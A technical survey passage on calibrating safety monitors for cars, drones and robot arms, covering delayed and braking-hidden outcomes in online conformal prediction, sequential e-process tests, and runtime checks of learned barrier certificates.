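where η is the step size and $d_{\max}$ the longest delay. An outcome that arrives before the next forecast counts as zero delay, so $d_{\max}$ is 4 for the five-step monitor. With $B$ = 1 m and η = 0.05 m, the bound is 25/$T$, compared with 21/$T$ without delay. The delay adds so little because, once the threshold exceeds $B$, only the few forecasts still open can push it further. In the worst case, a single threshold with the right bookkeeping is thus far cheaper than five chains.

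### Whether old outcomes still help

A long-run bound does not show whether an outcome from five steps ago is useful for the current forecast. El Halabi and Brandt extend Gibbs and Candès's bound on the gap at each step to outcomes that arrive H steps late. The extended bound depends on how much the ideal error level changes over H steps instead of one. If that level drifts steadily by 0.0000125 per step, a five-step delay raises the best step size from 0.005 to about 0.011 and the typical gap the bound allows from about 7 to 11 percentage points.

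One proposed diagnostic is the ratio $r = H/L$, where $H$ is the forecast horizon in steps and $L$ is the number of steps in which the correlation between errors falls to about 37%. For a five-step forecast, if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.95, $L$ is about 19.5 and $r$ is 0.26, so most of the correlation remains after the delay. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.6, $r$ is 2.6 and only 8% remains.

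Recalibration can improve little on a forecaster that is already good. El Halabi and Brandt cite a result by Wang and Hyndman (2026) that the errors of an optimal forecast H steps ahead are correlated only up to about H − 1 steps apart. A five-step monitor's newest score is exactly five steps old, just outside that range. Recalibration can therefore help mainly with persistent errors, such as those from a failed sensor, and much less with passing ones.

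El Halabi and Brandt tested the diagnostic on simulated error sequences, mostly 7,000 steps long, with a 90% target and delays of 1 to 40 steps. They scored intervals by their width plus 20 times the size of any miss, so lower scores are better. For independent errors, the delay made no difference, and raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.128 worsened the score from 4.15 to 4.43. When each error depended on the previous one, the best step size was large for $r$ well below 1 and dropped sharply near $r$ = 1. Plotting the scores against $r$ instead of the delay reduced the scatter between settings by 79%. The reduction was only 46% when just the size of the errors persisted, and 9 to 27% when the errors switched between two regimes, so $r$ is a good guide only for the simplest kind of dependence.

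Dividing each error by its usual size in the current situation generally helped when $r$ was below 1. It did harm at longer delays because the situation changed between the time of the forecast and its target time. Dividing by the true error size at the target time kept the advantage, but that size is not known in practice. A car approaching a corner should therefore scale its errors by how hard the corner is, even while it is still on the straight.

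After the average error suddenly jumped by four standard deviations, coverage over the last 100 steps took 102 steps to recover without extra delay, 131 with a delay of five steps and 114 with a delay of 40. The dips in coverage generally became deeper as the delay grew, but not consistently longer. El Halabi and Brandt suggest that the larger step sizes they selected for the longest delays partly compensated. They selected these step sizes using the same simulations, which an engineer on the road cannot do. The 100-step window also makes the recovery times look longer, since old misses stay in the average.

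### Outcomes that braking hides

A late outcome is eventually observed, but when an alarm makes the car brake, engineers never observe what would have happened without braking. Suppose the predicted margin is 0.05 m, below the 0.11 m threshold, so the car brakes and stays 0.30 m inside the limit. Without braking, the margin might have been 0.20 m or −0.10 m. Braking also affects the outcomes of the four earlier forecasts that are still pending, even if those forecasts raised no alarm.

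Using the braked outcome anyway makes the monitor less cautious. In the example, the score is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25 m, as if the forecast had been far too pessimistic. This score counts as a hit, which raises the error level, and it adds a low value to the list of scores. Both effects lower the threshold, so the better the brakes work, the fewer alarms the monitor will raise. Measured precision is misleading for the same reason. If braking prevented every collision, no alarm would be followed by a collision, and measured precision would be zero.

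The published experiments avoid the problem. Lin and colleagues let each simulated run continue to a collision or the time limit, whatever the monitor did. In the frisbee simulations, the drone's manoeuvres did not change the frisbee's flight, so the frisbee's true path was always available. A monitor that calibrates forecasts of other objects can keep scoring those forecasts after an alarm, unless the objects are pedestrians or drivers who react when the vehicle brakes.

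### Why the outcomes are missing

Recent methods for missing outcomes differ mainly in what they assume about why outcomes are missing. Several assume that outcomes go missing by chance. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, assume that the outcome at step $t$ becomes visible with a known probability $p_t$, and they divide each update by $p_t$. If only one outcome in ten is visible, each visible one counts ten times, which on average makes up for the nine hidden ones. They tested this on 2,400 samples from a task that involved locating devices in three buildings by signal strength, with feedback probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%. The miss rate converged to the 10% target.

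The method divides by $p_t$, which is zero at every alarm if the car always brakes on an alarm. The bound also fails, since it has the smallest $p_t$ in a denominator. For the method to work, engineers would have to make the car ignore some alarms at random. If it ignored one alarm in twenty and 60% of alarms were justified, about three of every 100 alarms would end in a collision. With η = 0.05 m, a single miss at an ignored alarm would also raise the threshold by 0.9 m, enough to keep the alarm on from then on.

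Wang and Simeone's method also reweights by known probabilities, for systems that can track only a few open forecasts at once and choose them at random. This limit does not affect the corridor car, because five open forecasts need almost no memory, but it could matter if a person had to judge each outcome. One useful rule from the method is that a bound that cannot fail needs no outcome, so an infinite threshold counts as a hit even if the car brakes.

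Tu and Giesecke (2026) prove in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* that no analysis of the recorded data can replace an assumption about the missing outcomes. If engineers see 90% of the outcomes and 5% of those are misses, the overall miss rate can be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%, depending on the hidden ones. Their long-run guarantee requires every outcome to have the same chance of becoming visible, regardless of its value. They report that their method was robust in tests where an outcome's value affected whether it became visible. An alarm that triggers braking is a more extreme case, because it hides every outcome where the predicted danger is greatest and none elsewhere.

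Tu and Giesecke also calibrate on related cases whose outcomes are already known, such as the day's returns of American shares when forecasting Japanese ones. In a test on hourly share returns, with a fifth of the target's outcomes visible, this raised coverage for the worst-covered tenth of shares to 85%, from 64% under standard conformal prediction. A monitor could similarly calibrate on other cars in a fleet, but if they all brake on alarms, the outcome without braking is missing for all of them. Tu and Giesecke also prove that data cannot confirm whether the related cases are similar enough.

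With *queried* feedback, the system decides when to ask for the true outcome. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that at each step either issues a prediction or asks for the true answer, but never both. Over $T$ steps, it asks at random on a share $T^{-1/3}$ of them, which is about 460 queries in 10,000 steps. Its expected coverage falls short of the target by an amount of order $T^{-1/3}$. One motivating example is screening prompts to a language model, where a person can label a prompt without changing it. Nobody can label a drive that did not take place, so a query would require the car to drive on for five steps without protection. The proof also assumes that the data sequence is fixed in advance, whereas braking changes every state that follows.

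*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* drops that last assumption, so later data may depend on earlier decisions. The system receives the true answer only if the prediction set contains it. Otherwise, it receives only a signal that the set missed. The method picks thresholds at random from a fixed list, favoring those that have done well. Its guarantee tightens slowly. With 20 candidate thresholds and a 10% target, the main term still allows at least ten percentage points of excess misses after 50,000 steps. In experiments, however, the miss rate stayed at or near the target. But the method needs hit-or-miss feedback at every step, which the monitor doesn't get after braking.

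### Counting only what stays visible

The most dangerous outcome, in which the car breaks the rule without any alarm, is still visible. When an alarm makes the car brake, the braking hides whether the alarm was necessary. Engineers can therefore find out that a threshold is too low, but they get no evidence that it is too high.

This suggests updating the error level only at silent steps whose outcome stayed visible. ACI's bound on excess misses holds for any sequence, so it holds for these selected steps regardless of why the other outcomes are missing. With δ = 0.1, γ = 0.005, a single error level and correct bookkeeping, at most a tenth of the selected steps plus 25 can be misses. If 300 of 1,000 steps are selected, a violation can follow at most 55 of them. Counting over all 1,000 steps would allow up to 125 misses.

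The drawback is that the threshold can get stuck. If a few very bad forecasts push the corridor car's threshold to 0.50 m, the alarm stays on at every step, and without silent steps nothing can bring the threshold down again. To release it, engineers need new drives in which an alarm does not trigger the brakes. They could run these in a simulator, for example, or on the road with the network's steering commands disconnected and a person driving. With a person driving, the outcomes reflect that person's driving rather than the network's, so they can correct the monitor only as far as the two drive alike.

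## Sequential tests that detect a broken safety certificate

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) raises its threshold when forecasts get worse, but it never establishes that an assumption behind the safety claim has failed. A sequential test can detect such a failure while the machine operates. Engineers state the assumption, for example that each forecast misses with a probability of at most 10%, and the test collects evidence against it at every step. If the assumption holds, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most α, however long the machine runs. An alarm does not repair the threshold, but it gives engineers a reason to stop the machine, switch controllers or recalibrate.

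### Evidence that engineers can check at every step

An ordinary statistical test is valid for a single look at a sample of a size fixed in advance. Repeating it at every step makes a false alarm more likely. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. When they recomputed the bound as data arrived, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%. Dividing the allowed false-alarm probability α among the looks restores the guarantee, but the test then needs more data to detect a real problem.

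An e-process avoids this. It is a running number $M_t$ that starts at 1, never becomes negative and measures the evidence against an assumption. While the assumption is true, its expected value is at most 1, whenever one stops. Engineers can build one by multiplying $M_t$ at each step by a factor whose expected value, given everything observed so far, is at most 1. This amounts to betting against the assumption with a starting capital of 1. If the assumption is true, the odds are fair or unfavourable, so the capital is unlikely to grow much. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that

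$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the test stops as soon as $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, and let $q$ be the probability that this happens if the assumption is true. Since $M_t$ is never negative, its expected value at the stopping time is at least $q/\alpha$. This expected value is also at most 1, so $q$ is at most $\alpha$.

### Testing the miss rate

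Suppose a monitor has a fixed threshold and an allowed error rate of δ = 0.1, and engineers accept a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm. They start the evidence at 1, multiply it by 2.8 after each miss and by 0.8 after each hit, and raise an alarm when it reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Misses in all of the first three steps would trigger the alarm, since 2.8³ is about 22.

If the miss rate is exactly 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so Ville's inequality applies. If the miss rate is 30%, the expected factor is 1.4. The alarm time depends on the average logarithm of the factor, because the factors multiply. At a 30% miss rate, this average is 0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 = 0.153. The logarithm of the alarm threshold, 20, is about 3.0, so the alarm comes after about 3.0/0.153, or 20, steps. It tends to come slightly later, because the last miss usually takes the evidence past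 the threshold.

| True miss rate | Expected factor | Typical change in the evidence per step | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | −15% | at most a 5% chance of any alarm |
| 10% | 1.0 | −9% | at most a 5% chance of any alarm |
| 15% | 1.1 | −3% | usually no alarm |
| 20% | 1.2 | +3% | 110 |
| 30% | 1.4 | +16% | 20 |
| 50% | 1.8 | +50% | 7 |

The factors come from the rule $1 + \lambda(e_t - \delta)$, where $e_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and λ is the size of the bet, here 2. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for any loss between 0 and 1. The row for 15% shows that a bet can be too large to detect a small violation. With λ = 0.5, the factors are 1.45 and 0.95, and a miss rate of 15% causes an alarm after about 250 steps. Timans and colleagues adjust λ during operation, using the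 average and variance of past losses. The false-alarm bound still holds as long as each bet depends only on earlier observations.

A late shift takes longer to detect. After 100 steps with exactly ten misses, the evidence in the example has fallen to about 0.00006. If the miss rate then rises to 30%, the alarm takes another 84 steps instead of 20. Timans and colleagues' bound on the delay grows in the same way with the time before the shift. Engineers can avoid this by starting a new test at every step and adding up the evidence from all the tests, a method called the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. It gives a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least $c$ steps, where $c$ is the alarm threshold. At ten readings per second, guaranteeing an average of at least one day requires $c$ = 864,000. A rise to 30% misses would then cause an alarm within about 90 steps on average,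 whenever it began.

The test does not require independent outcomes, but the miss probability must be at most 10% *given the past*. A five-step monitor can break this condition even if nothing is wrong, because neighbouring forecasts cover overlapping steps and one miss makes the next more likely. Engineers could run five tests, starting one step apart and each using every fifth forecast, and raise an alarm when any of them reaches 100. Each test then has a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, so the probability of any false alarm is at most 5%. At a 30% miss rate, a single test needs about 30 outcomes, or 150 steps, to reach 100, though the first of the five to reach it will usually do so sooner.

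The test also needs a fixed threshold. If ACI adjusts the threshold at the same time, it brings the miss rate back towards 10% and removes the evidence that the certificate is broken. Timans and colleagues point out that a generalisation of ACI adds up excess misses much as a test does, but uses the total to adjust the threshold.

### Any change or a harmful change

Sequential tests for machine learning began by testing a broader assumption, that the data are exchangeable. *Testing randomness*, by Vovk (2019), reviews the conformal test martingale, which he and his co-authors introduced in 2003. This method gives each new observation a p-value, the share of observations so far that look at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One can therefore bet against exchangeability by repeatedly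 multiplying a stake by a factor that averages 1 over uniform p-values, such as $1.5 - p$. This factor is 1.4 for a strange observation with $p$ = 0.1 and 0.6 for an ordinary one with $p$ = 0.9.

The bets may depend only on past p-values. *Betting on Moments*, a 2026 paper on such martingales, notes that if the bets could depend on the full data, the evidence would have to stay constant and the test could not detect anything. The rain detectors of Cai and Koutsoukos also multiply bets on p-values, but their p-values are not independent, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

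Vovk suggests retraining a predictor as soon as the test detects a change in the data, and *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) develops this idea. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions the assumption for models that adapt during operation, because changes to the model also change the scores being tested.

For a safety monitor, the larger difficulty is that a change in the data may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. From held-out data, they compute an upper bound on the original error rate, which is about 2.5 points above the measured rate with 1,000 cases. During operation, they update a lower bound on the average error rate that is valid at all times simultaneously. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. Each bound fails with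 probability at most α/2, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

One experiment applied this method to a classifier of handwritten digits, using three kinds of image distortion. Only shifting the digit within the image consistently did the classifier serious harm, although people would arguably find it the mildest of the three. In another experiment, the classifier produced sets of labels with 90% coverage, and only the densest of three levels of fog consistently reduced coverage by more than 5 points.

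Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran conformal test martingales on simulated data in which the proportions of two classes drifted slowly. One drift left the classifier's error rate almost unchanged and the other raised it substantially, but the martingales behaved similarly in both cases. They did not detect a harmful shift that was present from the first observation, because the shifted data were exchangeable among themselves. Even after a detection, the evidence can shrink as shifted data accumulate and no longer look unusual.

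*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the martingale to tolerate some harmless shifts. It weights the scores as in weighted conformal prediction, so it tests the assumption that only the mix of situations has changed and that the weights are right. A second martingale checks the inputs alone, and when it detects a change, the system starts estimating weights. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for weights to correct. If only the main one does, the relation between input and outcome has probably changed.

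In a test on medical spending data, the prediction intervals of an ordinary conformal method covered *more* outcomes after a shift, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted one did not. Prinster and colleagues also measured how long each method took to detect a real change in the relation between input and outcome, with a 1% false-alarm probability:

| Data | Weighted martingale (steps) | Error-rate test of Podkopaev and Ramdas (steps) |
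|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

A p-value measures how unusual an error was, whereas the error-rate test here used only hits and misses and also needed a separate held-out sample. The p-value test was therefore faster partly because it tests a broader assumption, which can fail even when safety has not suffered.

Early versions of *WATCH* omitted a condition from the main theorem, as Prinster and colleagues now state. This condition is that the next observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Successive steps of a drive break it, because the car's next position depends on its last position. The theorem can therefore apply to a sequence of separate runs but not to the steps within one. Computing the weights also requires a likelihood ratio, which Leong's experiments showed can be hard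 to estimate with many input variables.

### Testing a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate is a safety proof that includes a prediction about every step, so a test can check it within a single run. The certificate is a function $B$ of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and has an expected value at the next step no higher than its present value. A run that starts where $B$ = 0.05 leaves the safe set with probability at most 5%. This again follows from Ville's inequality, because $B$ divided by its starting value would have to grow from 1 to at least 20 for the run to leave.

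If $B$ is a neural network trained on recorded runs, the third property may never have held everywhere, or it may stop holding when the machine changes. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test it during operation, as Giacobbe and colleagues do for a related kind of certificate. The monitor only has to evaluate $B$ at each new state, so it needs no forecast and does not have to wait five steps for an outcome. If $d_{t+1}$ is the change in $B$ from step $t$ to step $t+1$, the evidence is

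$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(1+\lambda_t d_{t+1}).$$

If the third property holds, the expected change is zero or negative, so the expected factor is at most 1. The size of the bet is

$$\lambda_t = \min\left\{\max\left(\tfrac{S_t}{Q_t},0\right),\ 100,\ \tfrac{1}{B(x_t)}\right\},$$

where $S_t = 0.92\,S_{t-1} + d_t$ is a fading sum of recent changes and $Q_t$ is the same kind of sum for their squares. The limit $1/B(x_t)$ keeps the evidence from becoming negative, since $B$ can fall by at most its present value. Suppose $B$ has risen from 0.10 to 0.12 and then to 0.14. The ratio $S_t/Q_t$ is 50, but $1/B$ is only 7.1, so λ is 7.1. If $B$ then rises to 0.16, the evidence grows by 14%.

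Engineers could also bet $1/B$ at every step. The evidence is then $B$ divided by its starting value, so it depends heavily on where the run starts. Suppose $B$ falls from 0.4 to 0.04 and then climbs to 0.9. Betting at every step gives evidence of 2.25, far below the 20 needed at α = 0.05. The adaptive rule stops betting when recent changes are mostly downward. If it stopped for the whole fall and bet during the whole climb, the evidence would reach 22.5. In practice it reacts with some delay, so the evidence would be somewhat lower.

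If the longest possible run has $K$ steps, Cao and colleagues let the alarm threshold vary over the run as $a^{K-t}/\alpha$. With $a$ = 1 it is constant. With $a$ above 1 it starts high and falls to $1/\alpha$, which suppresses alarms from brief early fluctuations. With $a$ below 1 it starts low and rises to $1/\alpha$, which makes early alarms easier. Their theorem limits the probabilities of a first alarm at each step $s$ while the certificate is valid:

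$$\sum_{s=1}^{K} a^{K-s}\,P(\text{first alarm at step } s) \le \alpha.$$

The proof is the same as for Ville's inequality, with a different threshold at each step. If $a$ is at least 1, every weight in the sum is at least 1, so the total false-alarm probability is at most α. If $a$ is below 1, the smallest weight is $a^{K-1}$, and the bound rises to $\alpha/a^{K-1}$. Cao and colleagues show that if the threshold ever falls below $1/\alpha$, the false-alarm probability is no longer guaranteed to be at most α for every valid certificate.

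They tested the monitor on simulated systems with runs of 400 steps and α = 5%. For each system, they drew 1,000 starting points and simulated 1,000 runs from each. The results below are for a constant threshold.

| System | Certificate | Highest alarm rate from any start: direct / adaptive (%) | Starts with an alarm rate above 5%: direct / adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional system | valid | 4.8 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 |
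| Oscillator | valid | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Oscillator, extra push from step 100 | invalid | 100 / 92.0 | 18.1 / 82.1 |
| System with a learned controller and barrier | invalid | 69.4 / 96.3 | 24.0 / 79.0 |

With the valid certificates, alarm rates stayed below 5%. When the threshold started low, the bound was 13.6%, and the highest rates were 11.4% for the direct method and 3.5% for the adaptive one. Cao and colleagues proved that the other two certificates were invalid by finding a state at which the expected value of $B$ rises. The adaptive method detected the problem from most starting points, whereas the direct method did so mainly where $B$ started very low.

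The monitor detects only that the safety proof no longer applies, which does not always mean danger. The pushed oscillator never left its safe set, but 47% of its runs set off an alarm when the threshold started high. A run can also leave the safe set while the certificate is valid. A certificate with a starting value of 0.05 allows up to 5% of runs to do so, and these need not cause an alarm.

### Stopping a robot arm on the alarm

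Cao and colleagues also tested what happens when an alarm stops the machine. They used a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. A run was unsafe if the arm's state left a fixed workspace. They injected six faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, one combined the 90-degree rotation with a dead zone in which small commands had no effect, and two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. Testing each fault on all three tasks from ten starting positions gave 180 faulty runs, each up to 300 steps (15 seconds) long.

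For each task, they trained a barrier on 20 fault-free runs and 120 constructed unsafe states. The detectors described earlier for such models calibrate their thresholds on successful runs, but here the threshold follows from the theorem with α = 0.1. On an alarm, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its brakes.

The arm left the workspace in 83 of the 180 faulty runs (46.11%) without the stop and in 19 (10.56%) with it. Completed tasks fell from 12 (6.67%) to 10 (5.56%). All 12 completions without the stop were in runs with the 10-newton push, the only fault that never drove the arm out of the workspace, so there were few completions for the stop to prevent. Alarms went off in 137 of the faulty runs, and about half of those would have stayed inside the workspace even without the stop.

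These results used a threshold that started low, at 3.7, and rose to 10. The parameter $a$ was $e^{-1/300}$, so the false-alarm bound is

$$\frac{\alpha}{a^{K-1}} = 0.1 \times e^{299/300} \approx 0.27.$$

The theorem therefore allows false alarms in up to 27% of fault-free runs, although α was 10%. This bound can be reached. For example, the evidence could start at 1 and, at the first step, rise to 3.7 with probability 27% or drop to 0 otherwise, which keeps its expected value at 1. None of the 30 fault-free runs in the experiment set off an alarm, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

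| Threshold at the start | Threshold at the end | False-alarm bound | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the workspace despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 546 | 10 | 10% | 35.00% | 36.11% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 72.78% | 22.22% |
| 3.7 | 10 | 27% | 76.11% | 10.56% |

Even the lowest starting threshold missed some fast exits. With the 25-newton push in the drawer task, and with the 137- and 180-degree rotations in the bowl task, the arm sometimes left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds. The evidence had to reach about 4.2 by then. The monitor bets only after the barrier has begun to rise, so the evidence could not grow before that. Afterward, the limit on the bet keeps the evidence from growing by a larger factor than the barrier at any step. In extra runs of the bowl task with the two rotations, the alarm came after 23 to 38 steps, at nearly the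 same time as the exit. A simple check of the arm's distance from the workspace edge might catch such exits sooner, since it needs no accumulated evidence.

A stopped robot is safe but does not complete its task. Cao and colleagues therefore used runs collected with each fault to estimate how the arm now responded to commands, and corrected the commands accordingly. Over the same 180 faulty runs, task completion rose to 56.11%, and the arm left the workspace in only one run. Rotations and constant forces are easy to correct with a linear model, so other faults may be harder. The barrier also received 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions, that a real robot would have to estimate. Locking the brakes is safe for an arm on a table but would not be for an aircraft.

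The false-alarm guarantee applies to each run separately, because the evidence resets to 1 at the start of each run. To limit the chance of *any* false alarm in 1,000 runs to 5%, operators could allow each run a 0.005% chance, which raises the threshold from 20 to 20,000. At the same growth rate, the evidence would then take roughly three times as long to reach the threshold.

### Requiring evidence before reducing a safety margin

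If a test raises no alarm, the assumption may hold, or the test may not have collected enough evidence yet. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) therefore assumes that a smaller safety margin is inadequate until evidence supports it. The controller starts with a large margin that is known to be sufficient and switches to a smaller one only after collecting that evidence.

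The test starts from the assumption that the model's error exceeds the smaller margin with probability at least 10%. In the paper's example, the evidence is multiplied by 1.05 each time the error stays within the margin and by 0.55 each time it exceeds it. The evidence must again reach 20 to limit the chance of wrongly certifying a margin to 5%. This takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds the margin, and about 180 if it exceeds it 5% of the time.

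The certificate shows only that the risk was low enough at *some* earlier step. To use the margin now, Trakas and colleagues must assume known limits on how fast the risk can change with the robot's state, its commands and the disturbances. They withdraw a margin when conditions differ too much from those during the test, and start new tests at regular intervals.

They simulated a wheeled robot in a maze and allowed a 30% risk of exceeding the margin at each step. With the least cautious of their four variants, the average margin was about half the worst-case margin, and the robot needed 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. The risk never exceeded 30%. When ACI set the margin, the risk exceeded 30% at some step in 99.5% of runs, because ACI controls only the average over time.

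A 30% limit per step still gives only a weak guarantee over a whole run. The paper bounds the probability of leaving the safe set by adding the chance of a wrong certificate, here 20%, to the risk accumulated over the steps. This bound reaches 100% by the fifth step after the first possible certificate.
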